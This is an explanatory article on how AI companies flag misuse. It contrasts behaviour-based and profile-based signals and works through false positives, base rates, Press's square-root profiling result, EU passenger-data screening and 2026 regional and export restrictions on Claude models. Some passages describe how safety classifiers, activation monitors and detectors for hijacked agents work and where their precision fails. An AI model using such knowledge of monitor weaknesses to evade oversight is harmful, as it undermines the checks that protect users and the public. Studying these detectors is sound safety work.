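# Profile-based and behaviour-based flagging in AI misuse detection

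## What a misuse flag is and what evidence it can rest on

Misuse detection means finding people who use an AI service to do harm, such as breaking into computers, developing weapons, defrauding strangers, planning violence or copying the AI model itself on a large scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, leave most of this work to software because no staff could read everything users write. The software produces flags, which are marks on a prompt, a conversation or a whole account that lead to some action or review. For example, the model may decline to answer, or an employee may read the conversation.

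Behaviour-based flagging relies on what the user did, such as asking forty times for working attack code. Profile-based flagging relies on who the user is or appears to be, such as their nationality, employer, age or language. Real systems use both, and much of the argument about them concerns inputs that look like one kind of evidence but function as the other.

### One request through the system

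A user who asks a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing might work in a vaccine laboratory or might want to grow a weapon. Such a request is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the things OpenAI restricts and describes the checks in enough detail to trace how such a question would be handled.

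OpenAI trains the model to refuse some biological requests on its own. Every conversation also goes through a two-stage check. First, a fast classifier (an AI system that sorts text into categories) checks only whether the exchange concerns a restricted field, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses its output to the user until another check confirms or dismisses the suspicion.

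Saving computation is a good reason for this layering. A company has to screen all its traffic to catch a tiny part of it, so whatever runs on everything should use little computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers at Anthropic added very simple classifiers of this internal kind to ordinary external ones and, with other changes, cut computation to a fortieth of their baseline.

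Companies respond to a classifier's flag in different ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's 2026 models, the service passes the question to a model with less biological skill and tells the user about the switch. The checks also cover the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block, and a flag is not always a record of the user's conduct. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder response. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to get spam or malware, the company can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model.

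After a single exchange is flagged, the next stage gathers evidence about the account. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a set risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. Anthropic uses "hierarchical summarization", in which software summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that seems harmful only in aggregate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one case the company found with this and other tools, an operator who used Claude to run more than a hundred fake social media personas for paying political clients. A reviewer who saw only one reply to one political post would have had very little evidence of the operation.

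Human reviewers then examine some of the flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes how trained staff read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They may dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, human reviewers also audit the company's classifiers and decide edge cases.

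If an account fails review, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, make refusals stricter, remove access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, or suspend or ban the account. It may also invite the user to apply for verified access, which gives wider permissions to people who have proved their identity, role or purpose. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations affect the choice. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. It keeps the criteria flexible because a user who plans an attack may never mention the target, means and timing in the chat.

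Under the stricter refusal setting, the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests from an account that OpenAI has assessed as high risk, including requests it would grant to anyone else. The assessment may have started from the user's conduct, but it then works like a trait of the user, because it still applies in later conversations, whatever they are about.

### Conduct signals and profile signals

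A conduct signal is evidence of what a user did on the service, such as the content, sequence, volume or coordination of their requests, while a profile signal is evidence of who the user is or appears to be. Anthropic has used both against the same misuse.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a normal technique when a company applies it to its own models. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might also ask. The evidence of misuse was that variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds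 of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic's other method looked at the user's computer. From April 2026 its programming tool, Claude Code, checked whether users who connected through a proxy server had their system clock set to Shanghai or Urumqi time, and whether the server's address contained the domain of a Chinese company or AI laboratory. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes an Anthropic employee who called this an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation. Anthropic withdrew it after a user exposed it. A time zone is a proxy in the statistical sense: an input that is not a protected trait but tracks one closely. (A proxy server is something else, a relay that forwards a user's traffic and hides where it came from.)

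The user's age is another input. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals that include the user's stated age, how old the account is and the times of day when they are active, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

| Input | Kind | Reason | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for working malware | Conduct | The request is the misuse | Anthropic |
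| An uploaded image that matches a database of known child abuse images | Conduct | The upload is the offence | Anthropic |
| Repeated attempts to chain software flaws into one attack | Conduct | An attack needs this work, though defenders do it too | OpenAI |
| One prompt, slightly varied, tens of thousands of times | Conduct | Copying a model takes volume | Anthropic |
| Many accounts sending traffic in step | Conduct | Unrelated customers do not keep time with each other | Anthropic |
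| One payment method behind several accounts | Mixed | Families and firms share cards | Anthropic |
| Use of a proxy server | Mixed | Depends on the misuse sought | The Decoder |
| Hours of activity | Mixed | Depends on the comparison | OpenAI |
| A request to make clumsy English sound native | Mixed | Fraudsters and honest writers both ask | Anthropic |
| A clock set to Shanghai time | Profile | Tracks location and nationality | The Decoder |
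| Request data that match a rival laboratory's staff profiles | Profile | Points to an employer | Anthropic |
| Stated age | Profile | A trait | OpenAI |
| Verified status as a security researcher | Profile | A role, and it counts in the user's favour | OpenAI |

Most inputs can be sorted by asking whether they are part of the misuse and whether innocent members of some group would show them just as often as guilty ones. An input is part of the misuse if the misuser has to do it, or something like it, to cause the harm. A request for malware is part of the misuse, and few innocent people make one. A clock set to Shanghai time is the opposite case, because nobody needs a Chinese time zone to copy a model and every honest programmer in Shanghai has one. The user who discovered the time zone check also pointed out that a skilled attacker could easily get round it, which would leave it flagging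 the honest programmers.

Hours of activity, one of the mixed rows, can be evidence of conduct or of a trait, depending on what the company compares them with. DeepSeek's accounts showed coordinated timing, which is conduct. Anthropic interpreted it as load balancing, the spreading of traffic over many accounts to raise throughput and avoid detection. OpenAI uses hours of activity to estimate a user's age, which is a trait. A rule that flagged any activity at three in the morning would catch night-shift nurses, insomniacs and people in distant time zones.

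Someone running a network of false accounts may pay for them all with one card, but so may a parent or a small firm with several accounts. It therefore makes sense to use a shared card for account linking, which means working out that one person or group runs several accounts. Whether that person or group is doing anything wrong depends on what they send from the accounts.

How strongly a proxy server counts as evidence depends on the misuse the company is looking for. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and resellers use proxy services to get around this. If the company suspects someone of breaking that regional rule (which concerns eligibility, a separate matter from a suspected attack), the proxy is the means of breaking it. A proxy is much weaker evidence of distillation. Anthropic found a proxy network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic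 with unrelated customers' requests, so a flag on the proxy alone would have caught both.

The language case is the most likely to mislead a designer, because asking for better English looks like conduct. A gang that posed as hiring managers gave Claude badly written messages and asked for versions that a native speaker might have written. The polishing helped the fraud, but non-native speakers routinely make the same request for job applications and emails to landlords, so a flag on it would flag people for their first language. The gang's impersonation of real companies' hiring managers was better evidence of misuse.

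An input can pass the test and still be inconclusive. Anthropic banned an actor who was building tools to collect leaked passwords for security cameras, and noted that some of the techniques were dual use and that only the full context showed whether the use was malicious. The test also depends on how innocent users behave, which a company may know only roughly. Finally, signals differ in how strongly they indicate misuse. The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more common a signal is among misusers than among innocent users.

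### Where the distinction comes from

Social networks dealt with a version of this problem after the Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then chief innovation officer of Graphika, a company that studied such campaigns, distinguished between manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. She observed that the American public argued mostly about actors (who is a Russian troll?) and governments about content, while technology companies had tried to address behaviour.

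François's account suggests why behaviour suited the companies better than actors or content as a basis for detection. Well-funded actors hide behind news outlets that look independent, and no major platform's terms at the time explicitly barred governments from running covert influence campaigns. Content is visible to everyone, but human rights law protects much of what governments call harmful. Deceptive behaviour has a recognisable purpose, to make a few people appear as influential as many.

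Facebook built its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour to act on what accounts did, whoever ran them and whatever they said. The term covers groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing, with fake accounts at the centre. Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what such campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable from authentic users. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs in the removed material, but Facebook had not based the removal on them.

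Coordination alone would have been a poor test. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor pointing out that political campaigns routinely organise their supporters' posts. Facebook answered that its definition requires fake accounts. That seems right, and it fits the sorting test, because honest campaigners coordinate as much as dishonest ones but have far less use for fake accounts.

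Even so, Facebook's policy continued to take some account of who the actor was. In his post, Gleicher promised the broadest enforcement when a foreign actor or a government was responsible, up to removing everything connected with the operation and the people behind it. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current rule of Facebook's parent company, applies "agnostic of content or ideology" but defines foreign interference by where the operators are. The rule does not treat any nationality as suspect by itself. Location counts only after the company has found deception, and the operators must be in a different country from the people they target.

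François's scheme needs one adjustment for AI services. Actors correspond to profile signals, but behaviour and content both fall under conduct, because typing a request to a chatbot is itself an action. Content is also better evidence on AI services than it was on Facebook, since a request for malware can be the misuse, while a political post seldom is. Distillation most resembles the Facebook cases in that the text is unremarkable and the evidence is in how the accounts are arranged.

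### The vocabulary of error

Any of these signals will sometimes point at the wrong person. An account is either engaged in the misuse or innocent, and the system either flags it or leaves it alone:

| | Engaged in misuse | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | True positive | False positive |
| **No flag** | False negative | True negative |

A false positive is a flag on an innocent account. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the system flags, while precision is the share of flagged accounts that are engaged in misuse. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, though people often confuse them. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are engaged in the misuse the system is meant to detect. Most classifiers give a score, and the threshold is the score at which the system raises a flag. With a lower threshold, the system flags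 more accounts engaged in misuse and more innocent accounts.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It included a safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its tests the number of biology questions that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Raising the threshold alone could also have reduced the number of blocks, but the classifier would have missed more misuse. Anthropic aimed to make the classifier better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, which can reduce one type of error without increasing the other.

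Companies do not always count errors as the table does. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside its scope, and dual-use biology is inside that scope. If a real vaccine researcher asks about a failing virus experiment and gets the weaker model, that is not a false positive by Anthropic's definition, but it is by the account-based one, because the researcher is innocent. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the company used.

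The same caution applies to the best figure available from live use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one in 2,000. This includes justified refusals, so the rate of mistaken refusals can be no higher. But the figure measures traffic, not accounts, and a heavy user has many more chances of being refused than a light one. It also doesn't show the precision, which depends on the base rate of misuse. If misuse is rare enough, Bayes' rule implies that most flags will fall on innocent people even at an error rate this low.

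## Estimating how many innocent users a flag will catch

Bayes' rule lets a company estimate, before it switches a detector on, how many of the flags will be wrong. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of misuse given the signal = odds of misuse beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is one misuser for every 100 innocent users, and misusers show some signal fifty times as often as innocent users do. Among the accounts that show the signal, there will then be one misuser for every two innocent users. If there is instead one misuser for every 100,000 innocent users, the same signal will flag 2,000 innocent users for every misuser.

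### A service with ten million accounts

A hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. One group of users, say those who connect from a particular country, holds a tenth of the accounts and has five times the misuse rate of everyone else. The same steps apply to real numbers.

If each million accounts outside the group counts as one share of the misusers and the group's million counts as five, there are fourteen shares in total. The group therefore contains 5/14 of the 100 misusers, or about 36, and the other nine million accounts contain 64. If the company flags the whole group, it catches those 36 people along with 999,964 innocent ones.

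The likelihood ratio for belonging to the group is about 3.6, because 36% of misusers belong to it and 10% of innocent users do. This is lower than five because five compares the misuse rates of members and non-members. Membership moves the odds that a user is a misuser from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 28,000, so it is evidence of misuse, but almost every member is innocent. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* makes the same distinction in a criminal case. If a culprit left a trace that matches m people in a population of N, a match multiplies the probability that a person is guilty by N/m, but raises it to only 1/m.

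Suppose the company has a conduct signal that fires on 80% of misusers and 0.01% of innocent accounts, a likelihood ratio of 8,000. It flags 80 misusers and about 1,000 innocent users, a precision of 7.4%. At twenty minutes per account, reviewers could check those accounts in 360 hours. The million accounts flagged by group would take them about 333,000 hours, a year's work for more than 160 people.

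Even with this signal, more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent. For half of its flags to be right, it could flag at most one in every 125,000 innocent accounts.

### How good real conduct signals are

That result depends mostly on the assumed false positive rate of 0.01%, and flagging based on behaviour does not guarantee a rate that low. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked runs well, scoring a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were hijacked and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. When 0.1% of runs were hijacked, that figure fell to 0.4%.

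Those figures imply that the detector flagged about a fifth of the harmless runs, so its likelihood ratio is about four. That is hardly better than the ratio for group membership in the example above. A better detector in the same tests reached a precision of 24% when 2% of runs were hijacked, though it caught only 68% of the attacks.

Precision also depended on which harmless runs the testers included. The weaker detector's precision at 2% was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary ones and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. For an AI company, the hard cases are people like the vaccine researcher with the failing virus experiment. A company that tests its classifier only on ordinary requests, such as recipes and homework, will greatly overestimate its precision among virologists.

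Developers often test detectors on data in which misuse is much more common than in real use. *PhreshPhish* (2025) is a collection of web pages for testing detectors of phishing sites, which are fake sites that steal passwords. Phishing pages make up 46% of its test set. *PhreshPhish* therefore also includes benchmarks with shares from 5% down to 0.05%, and every model tested did worse as the share fell. Even 0.05% is fifty times the base rate in the ten-million-account example.

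A sound way to fix the false positive rate is to set the threshold on innocent traffic, which a company has in abundance. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) does this for detectors of cyberattack work. However, the paper's summary score averages performance over false positive rates of up to 10%. At 10%, the example service would flag a million innocent accounts, as many as if it had flagged the whole group, so a good score over that range is weak evidence of good performance at 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, a company would need to test about 30,000 innocent accounts without a single false alarm.

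A company also has to convert a rate per request into a rate per account. At Anthropic's live refusal rate of one request in 2,000, someone who sends a thousand requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals fell at random. In practice they cluster, so a virologist will get many and a novelist perhaps none. Still, a system that flagged an account after one hit could make only about one error in ten million requests if it were to flag just 0.01% of innocent accounts that send a thousand requests each. This is a good reason to base account flags on a pattern of requests.

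Finally, the company has to estimate the base rate, because undetected misusers do not appear in its records. Random sampling helps little, since reviewers who drew 10,000 accounts from the example service would most likely find no misusers. The company can instead review the flagged accounts, count the confirmed misusers and divide by the share of staged attacks that the detector catches. With 80 confirmed misusers and a catch rate of 80%, the estimate is 100. Real misusers may hide better than the company's testers, in which case the true number is higher.

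### Adding the trait to the conduct signal

A company could use group membership to sort the accounts that the conduct signal has already flagged. Assume for now that the signal flags 80% of misusers and 0.01% of innocent users, whether or not they belong to the group.

| What the company flags | Misusers | Innocent users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 36 | 999,964 | 0.004% |
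| Everyone who shows the conduct signal | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Group members who show the signal | 29 | 100 | 22% |
| Other users who show the signal | 51 | 900 | 5.4% |

A trait alone is useless for finding rare misuse, but it can make a practical difference when combined with a strong conduct signal. Suppose the company's reviewers have time for 129 of the 1,080 flagged accounts. If they start with flagged accounts from the group that has the trait, they will find about 29 misusers, compared with about ten if they choose accounts at random. An objection to this ordering would have to rest on law or fairness rather than arithmetic.

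Reviewers who spent all their time on the group would also miss the 51 flagged misusers outside it, and a misuser who learned of the rule might open an account that appeared to belong elsewhere. More evidence about conduct would usually help more than information about group membership. Suppose half of all misusers and 1% of innocent users show a second conduct signal, again independently of the first. Accounts showing both signals would include 40 misusers and ten innocent people, a precision of 80%, and the company would not need to know where anyone was from.

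### Testing whether the trait adds information

The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose the group has more misuse only because its members are five times as likely to run automated scripts, and scripts are what set off the conduct signal. Innocent members who run scripts will set it off too. The 1,000 false flags then split into about 357 inside the group and 643 outside, and precision is 7.4% in both, so the trait adds no information about an account that has already shown the signal.

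Reviewing the group's flags first can even mean starting with the less reliable ones. If half of the 1,000 false flags fell inside the group, precision would be 5.4% there and 9.3% outside, even though the group has five times the misuse rate. A group's higher misuse rate is therefore not enough to justify using the trait alongside conduct.

A company can use its own records to test whether a profile trait helps predict misuse once conduct is taken into account. Reviewers judge every flagged account, or a random sample, and the company compares the share of confirmed cases among accounts with and without the trait that have the same conduct score. With many scores and several traits, the usual tool is logistic regression, which estimates the odds of misuse from all the inputs together. The company fits one model with the trait and one without, then checks whether the trait improves predictions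 on cases not used to fit the models. With 1,080 reviewed flags, a difference between 22% and 5% would be obvious, but one between 10% and 7% could not be reliably distinguished from chance.

Comparisons should be between accounts with the same score. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* similarly compares groups by estimated risk, using police searches for weapons. Officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people who were likely to be armed, they could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, including far fewer of minorities. Most of the unnecessary burden on minorities in that case came from poor use of the evidence about risk, and better ranking would have removed much of it.

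The reviewers should not see the trait while they judge. *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Thönnes and Vavoula, Verfassungsblog, 2023) cites studies suggesting that people more readily accept automated results that match their stereotypes. If reviewers expect people with the trait to be guilty, they will confirm more flags on those people, and the trait will look informative when the test has only measured the reviewers' expectations.

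If the trait still adds information after a fair test, it may reflect conduct the company isn't measuring, and it is worth finding out what the misusers in the group do that the detector misses.

### Whom to check when reviewers are scarce

Companies may also use estimated risk to decide how often to check each account. For example, they might check a user nine times as often if that user is nine times as likely to be a misuser. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), the computational scientist William Press proved that checking in proportion to risk is no better than ignoring the risk altogether.

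Press imagined a checkpoint where guards pick people for a search and keep no record of whom they have already searched. One person among n is the culprit. Write pᵢ for the probability that it is person i, and qᵢ for the chance that any given check falls on person i. If person i is the culprit, the guards will need 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach them, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a four. Nobody knows who the culprit is, so the guards have to average over all the possibilities:

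expected checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

If the guards check everyone equally often, each q is 1/n and the sum is n. If they check in proportion to risk, each q equals p, so every term is 1 and the sum is again n. Press used the term "strong profiling" for checking people at least in proportion to their risk. It wastes effort because the guards keep searching the same high-risk innocent people.

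To find the best rule, consider a small increase in the checks on person i. It shortens the expected search at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². As long as this rate is higher for one person than for another, the guards gain by moving checks towards the person with the higher rate. They can gain nothing more when it is the same for everyone, which happens when each q is proportional to the square root of p. (The blog post *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* gets the same answer formally with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint.) The expected number of checks is then the square of the sum of the square roots:

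expected checks = (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √pₙ)²

As Vieira, in *Sqrt-biased sampling*, points out, this is never more than n, and it equals n when everyone carries the same risk.

Suppose 10 of 100 accounts carry half of the total risk. Each of the ten is then nine times as risky as each of the other ninety, so under the square-root rule it gets checked three times as often.

| How reviewers choose accounts | Checks needed if the misuser is one of the ten | Checks needed if the misuser is one of the ninety | Average |
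|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| By the square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Proportional checking finds a high-risk misuser five times as fast as equal checking, but it takes so much longer to find a low-risk one that the gain disappears.

Press's theorem is about repeated checks, and it holds for a hundred people as well as for a hundred million. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* instead attributed the result to the base-rate problem, in which nonterrorists vastly outnumber terrorists. That problem is real, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

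The square-root rule is best only for a searcher who can't keep track of who has already been checked. If reviewers keep a list and check each of the 100 accounts once, starting with the riskiest, they will find the misuser after about 30 checks on average. Press acknowledged this ordered search, describing it as what an omnipotent authoritarian might do, and considered cases where it is not feasible. AI companies do keep records, so for a single search they should work down the list.

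The theorem is relevant when checks have to be repeated, either because an account that was clean in March may be used for fraud in April or because a reviewer can fail to recognise misuse. Press also covered the case where a check on person i recognises the culprit only with probability sᵢ. The best rule is then to check people in proportion to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ, so people whose guilt is harder to recognise get more checks. As the chance of recognition falls, the square-root rule comes closer to the best ordered search, which also has to recheck the same people.

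This makes the rule a reasonable guide for a small review team that repeatedly samples accounts from a service in constant use. It doesn't apply to automated classifiers that scan every prompt, because there is no limited number of checks to divide among users.

The rule also helps little when the trait is a weak predictor of misuse. In the ten-million-account example, reviewers who followed it would check group members about 2.2 times as often as other users, but the expected number of checks needed to find any particular misuser would fall only from 10 million to about 9 million.

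### Error rates in air-passenger screening

European police have screened hundreds of millions of travellers with a system of this kind. Under an EU directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data to national police units, whose software compares it with police databases and patterns of suspicious travel. Officers then review each match by hand. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) let the screening continue within limits. It noted that review had shown at least five out of six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches.

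The figure comes from a European Commission working document (2020). Software picked out 0.25% of passengers in 2018 and 0.59% in 2019, and officers confirmed the match for 0.04% and 0.11% of all passengers. So 84% of the matches were wrong in 2018 and 81% in 2019, and "at least" five out of six slightly overstates the error for 2019.

The Commission wrote that the systems "deliver targeted results". EDRi, a European digital rights network, called the five-in-six figure ample evidence that the analysis was unsuitable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*. Both relied on the same data, but the Commission counted errors as a share of all passengers and EDRi as a share of the people flagged. In the terms used here, the false positive rate in 2019 was about 0.5% and the precision about 19%.

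Thönnes and Vavoula wrote that searching for so few offenders among so many passengers makes "extremely high false positive rates" a mathematical near-certainty. They use the term loosely, since the false positive rate was low, but they are right that most flags are wrong when offenders are so rare. They add that the Court didn't address this or say how many false matches would be too many. An AI company has an even harder problem. At the 2019 false positive rate, the example service would flag about 48,000 innocent accounts in its search for 100 misusers.

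However, the five-in-six figure is a poor measure of how well profiling works, because many of the errors were cases of mistaken identity. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who shares a name with someone on a watch list. *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021) gives similar spellings as one cause and adds that booking data often lack a date of birth. Patterns are closer to the flags an AI company might use. They pick out, for example, people who book through a travel agency known to serve traffickers, or who choose a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would take.

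Germany publishes more detail. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to members of parliament, reports that the software handled about 177 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. It produced 242,427 cases from databases and only 4,615 from patterns. Officers confirmed 100,406 cases, or 41%. The government gave one figure for both kinds, so the precision of the patterns is unknown. Police had 83 patterns in use in October 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

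Precision in Germany seems to have improved a great deal. Officers confirmed fewer than 2% of matches in 2019 and, according to another Bundestag paper, about 20% in 2022. But the recent figures combine a passenger's repeated hits into one case and the older ones may not, so some of the improvement may come from a difference in how hits were counted.

A confirmed match is also not necessarily a criminal. Police databases include witnesses and possible victims, and many of the German matches concerned wanted objects. In 2025, police encountered 12,819 people they were looking for, and an arrest warrant was the reason in 1,556 cases. Those 1,556 cases amount to about one passenger in 114,000, close to the base rate in the ten-million-account example. If only arrest warrants count as success, the German system's precision falls from 41% to 0.6%. A company that publishes a precision figure should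 also publish what its reviewers had to find to confirm a flag.

The Court accepted the error rate because officers review every match, and it held that the system's suitability depends essentially on that review. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officers can review the results meaningfully when they face thousands of false matches. The German workload does not look impossible on paper. The police unit has 100 posts, so if all its staff reviewed matches, each would handle about eleven cases per working day.

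## Separating rules about who may use a service from suspicion of misuse

An eligibility rule makes access depend on a trait, such as being above a minimum age or in a supported country. A company has to establish that trait to apply the rule, even when it doesn't suspect misuse. A student in Shanghai who asks Claude for help with a statistics course is breaking Anthropic's regional rule, but nothing she has done suggests an attack, a fraud or an attempt to copy the model.

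Showing that a user is ineligible takes different evidence from showing misuse. A country rule depends only on where the user is, not on the share of users there who misuse the service. The responses should differ too. If a company finds a user ineligible, it can refuse service, name the rule and let the user show that the finding is mistaken. A misuse flag can lead to a reviewer reading the user's conversations, and it can count against the account later.

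Ineligible users can also be far more common than misusers, which makes it easy to misread a signal. Suppose 100,000 accounts show some sign of being in China, 90,000 of them are there, and 500 are copying the model. A company that used the sign to enforce a regional rule would be right about 90% of the accounts, but if it also treated all of them as suspected copyists, it would be wrong about 99.5%.

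### Anthropic's rules on region and ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its existing exclusion of companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to firms that such companies own, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that excluded companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule bars any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

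The main reason Anthropic gave was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. If that is right, ownership matters regardless of anyone's intentions, and a subsidiary's clean record doesn't remove the concern. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the aim was to limit Beijing's use of the technology for military and intelligence purposes.

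Anthropic also said that these companies might distil its models and compete with American and allied firms. These are weaker grounds for an eligibility rule, because competition isn't misuse and distillation is conduct that a provider can look for directly in its traffic.

The rule is based on company ownership and does not mention nationality. A Chinese citizen who works for a British company in London may use Claude at work, while a British citizen at the London subsidiary of a Chinese company may not. Using ownership makes the rule easier to apply, because companies have owners on record, and avoids treating nationality as a sign of loyalty. But it excludes subsidiary staff who do ordinary work and have no contact with the parent company's government.

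Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 80% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 48% of the German firm, just under the limit, but it still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula, though its broader wording about control suggests that the German firm would be barred.

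The rule costs Anthropic revenue and may undermine its own purpose. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions. It also called the policy the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers based on foreign ownership. Dawn noted that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China had spurred the growth of Chinese models. If excluded customers move to those models, American companies can no longer see what those customers do with AI.

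A year later, Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported, citing Anthropic, that the Chinese government had used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to pick possible targets for "control". The fear of state misuse was therefore well founded, which gives the rule some support, but the rule had not kept that user out. The case was serious much more because Claude was used to select people for surveillance than because of where the user was.

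### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government responded to a problem with a model's safeguards by restricting who could use it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

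Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although the order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A company that receives a prompt can see the account, the payment details and the network the request came from, but none of these establishes citizenship. A Canadian in Boston looks the same as an American in the next office. To exclude foreigners, the company therefore has to make citizens prove their citizenship, which for a product like Fable 5 would mean collecting identity documents from an enormous number of people the rule does not target.

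Business customers make this harder, because the account holder is often not the person using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, lists internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that pass requests to a model automatically. A customer's foreign staff might use Fable 5 through a sales platform without knowing it. Anthropic would see only the corporate account and would not know who had sent the request, or whether a person had sent it at all.

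#### The legal authority

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He required a licence for any export of the models or any transfer to a foreign national in the United States, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

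Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department inform a company that certain exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence.

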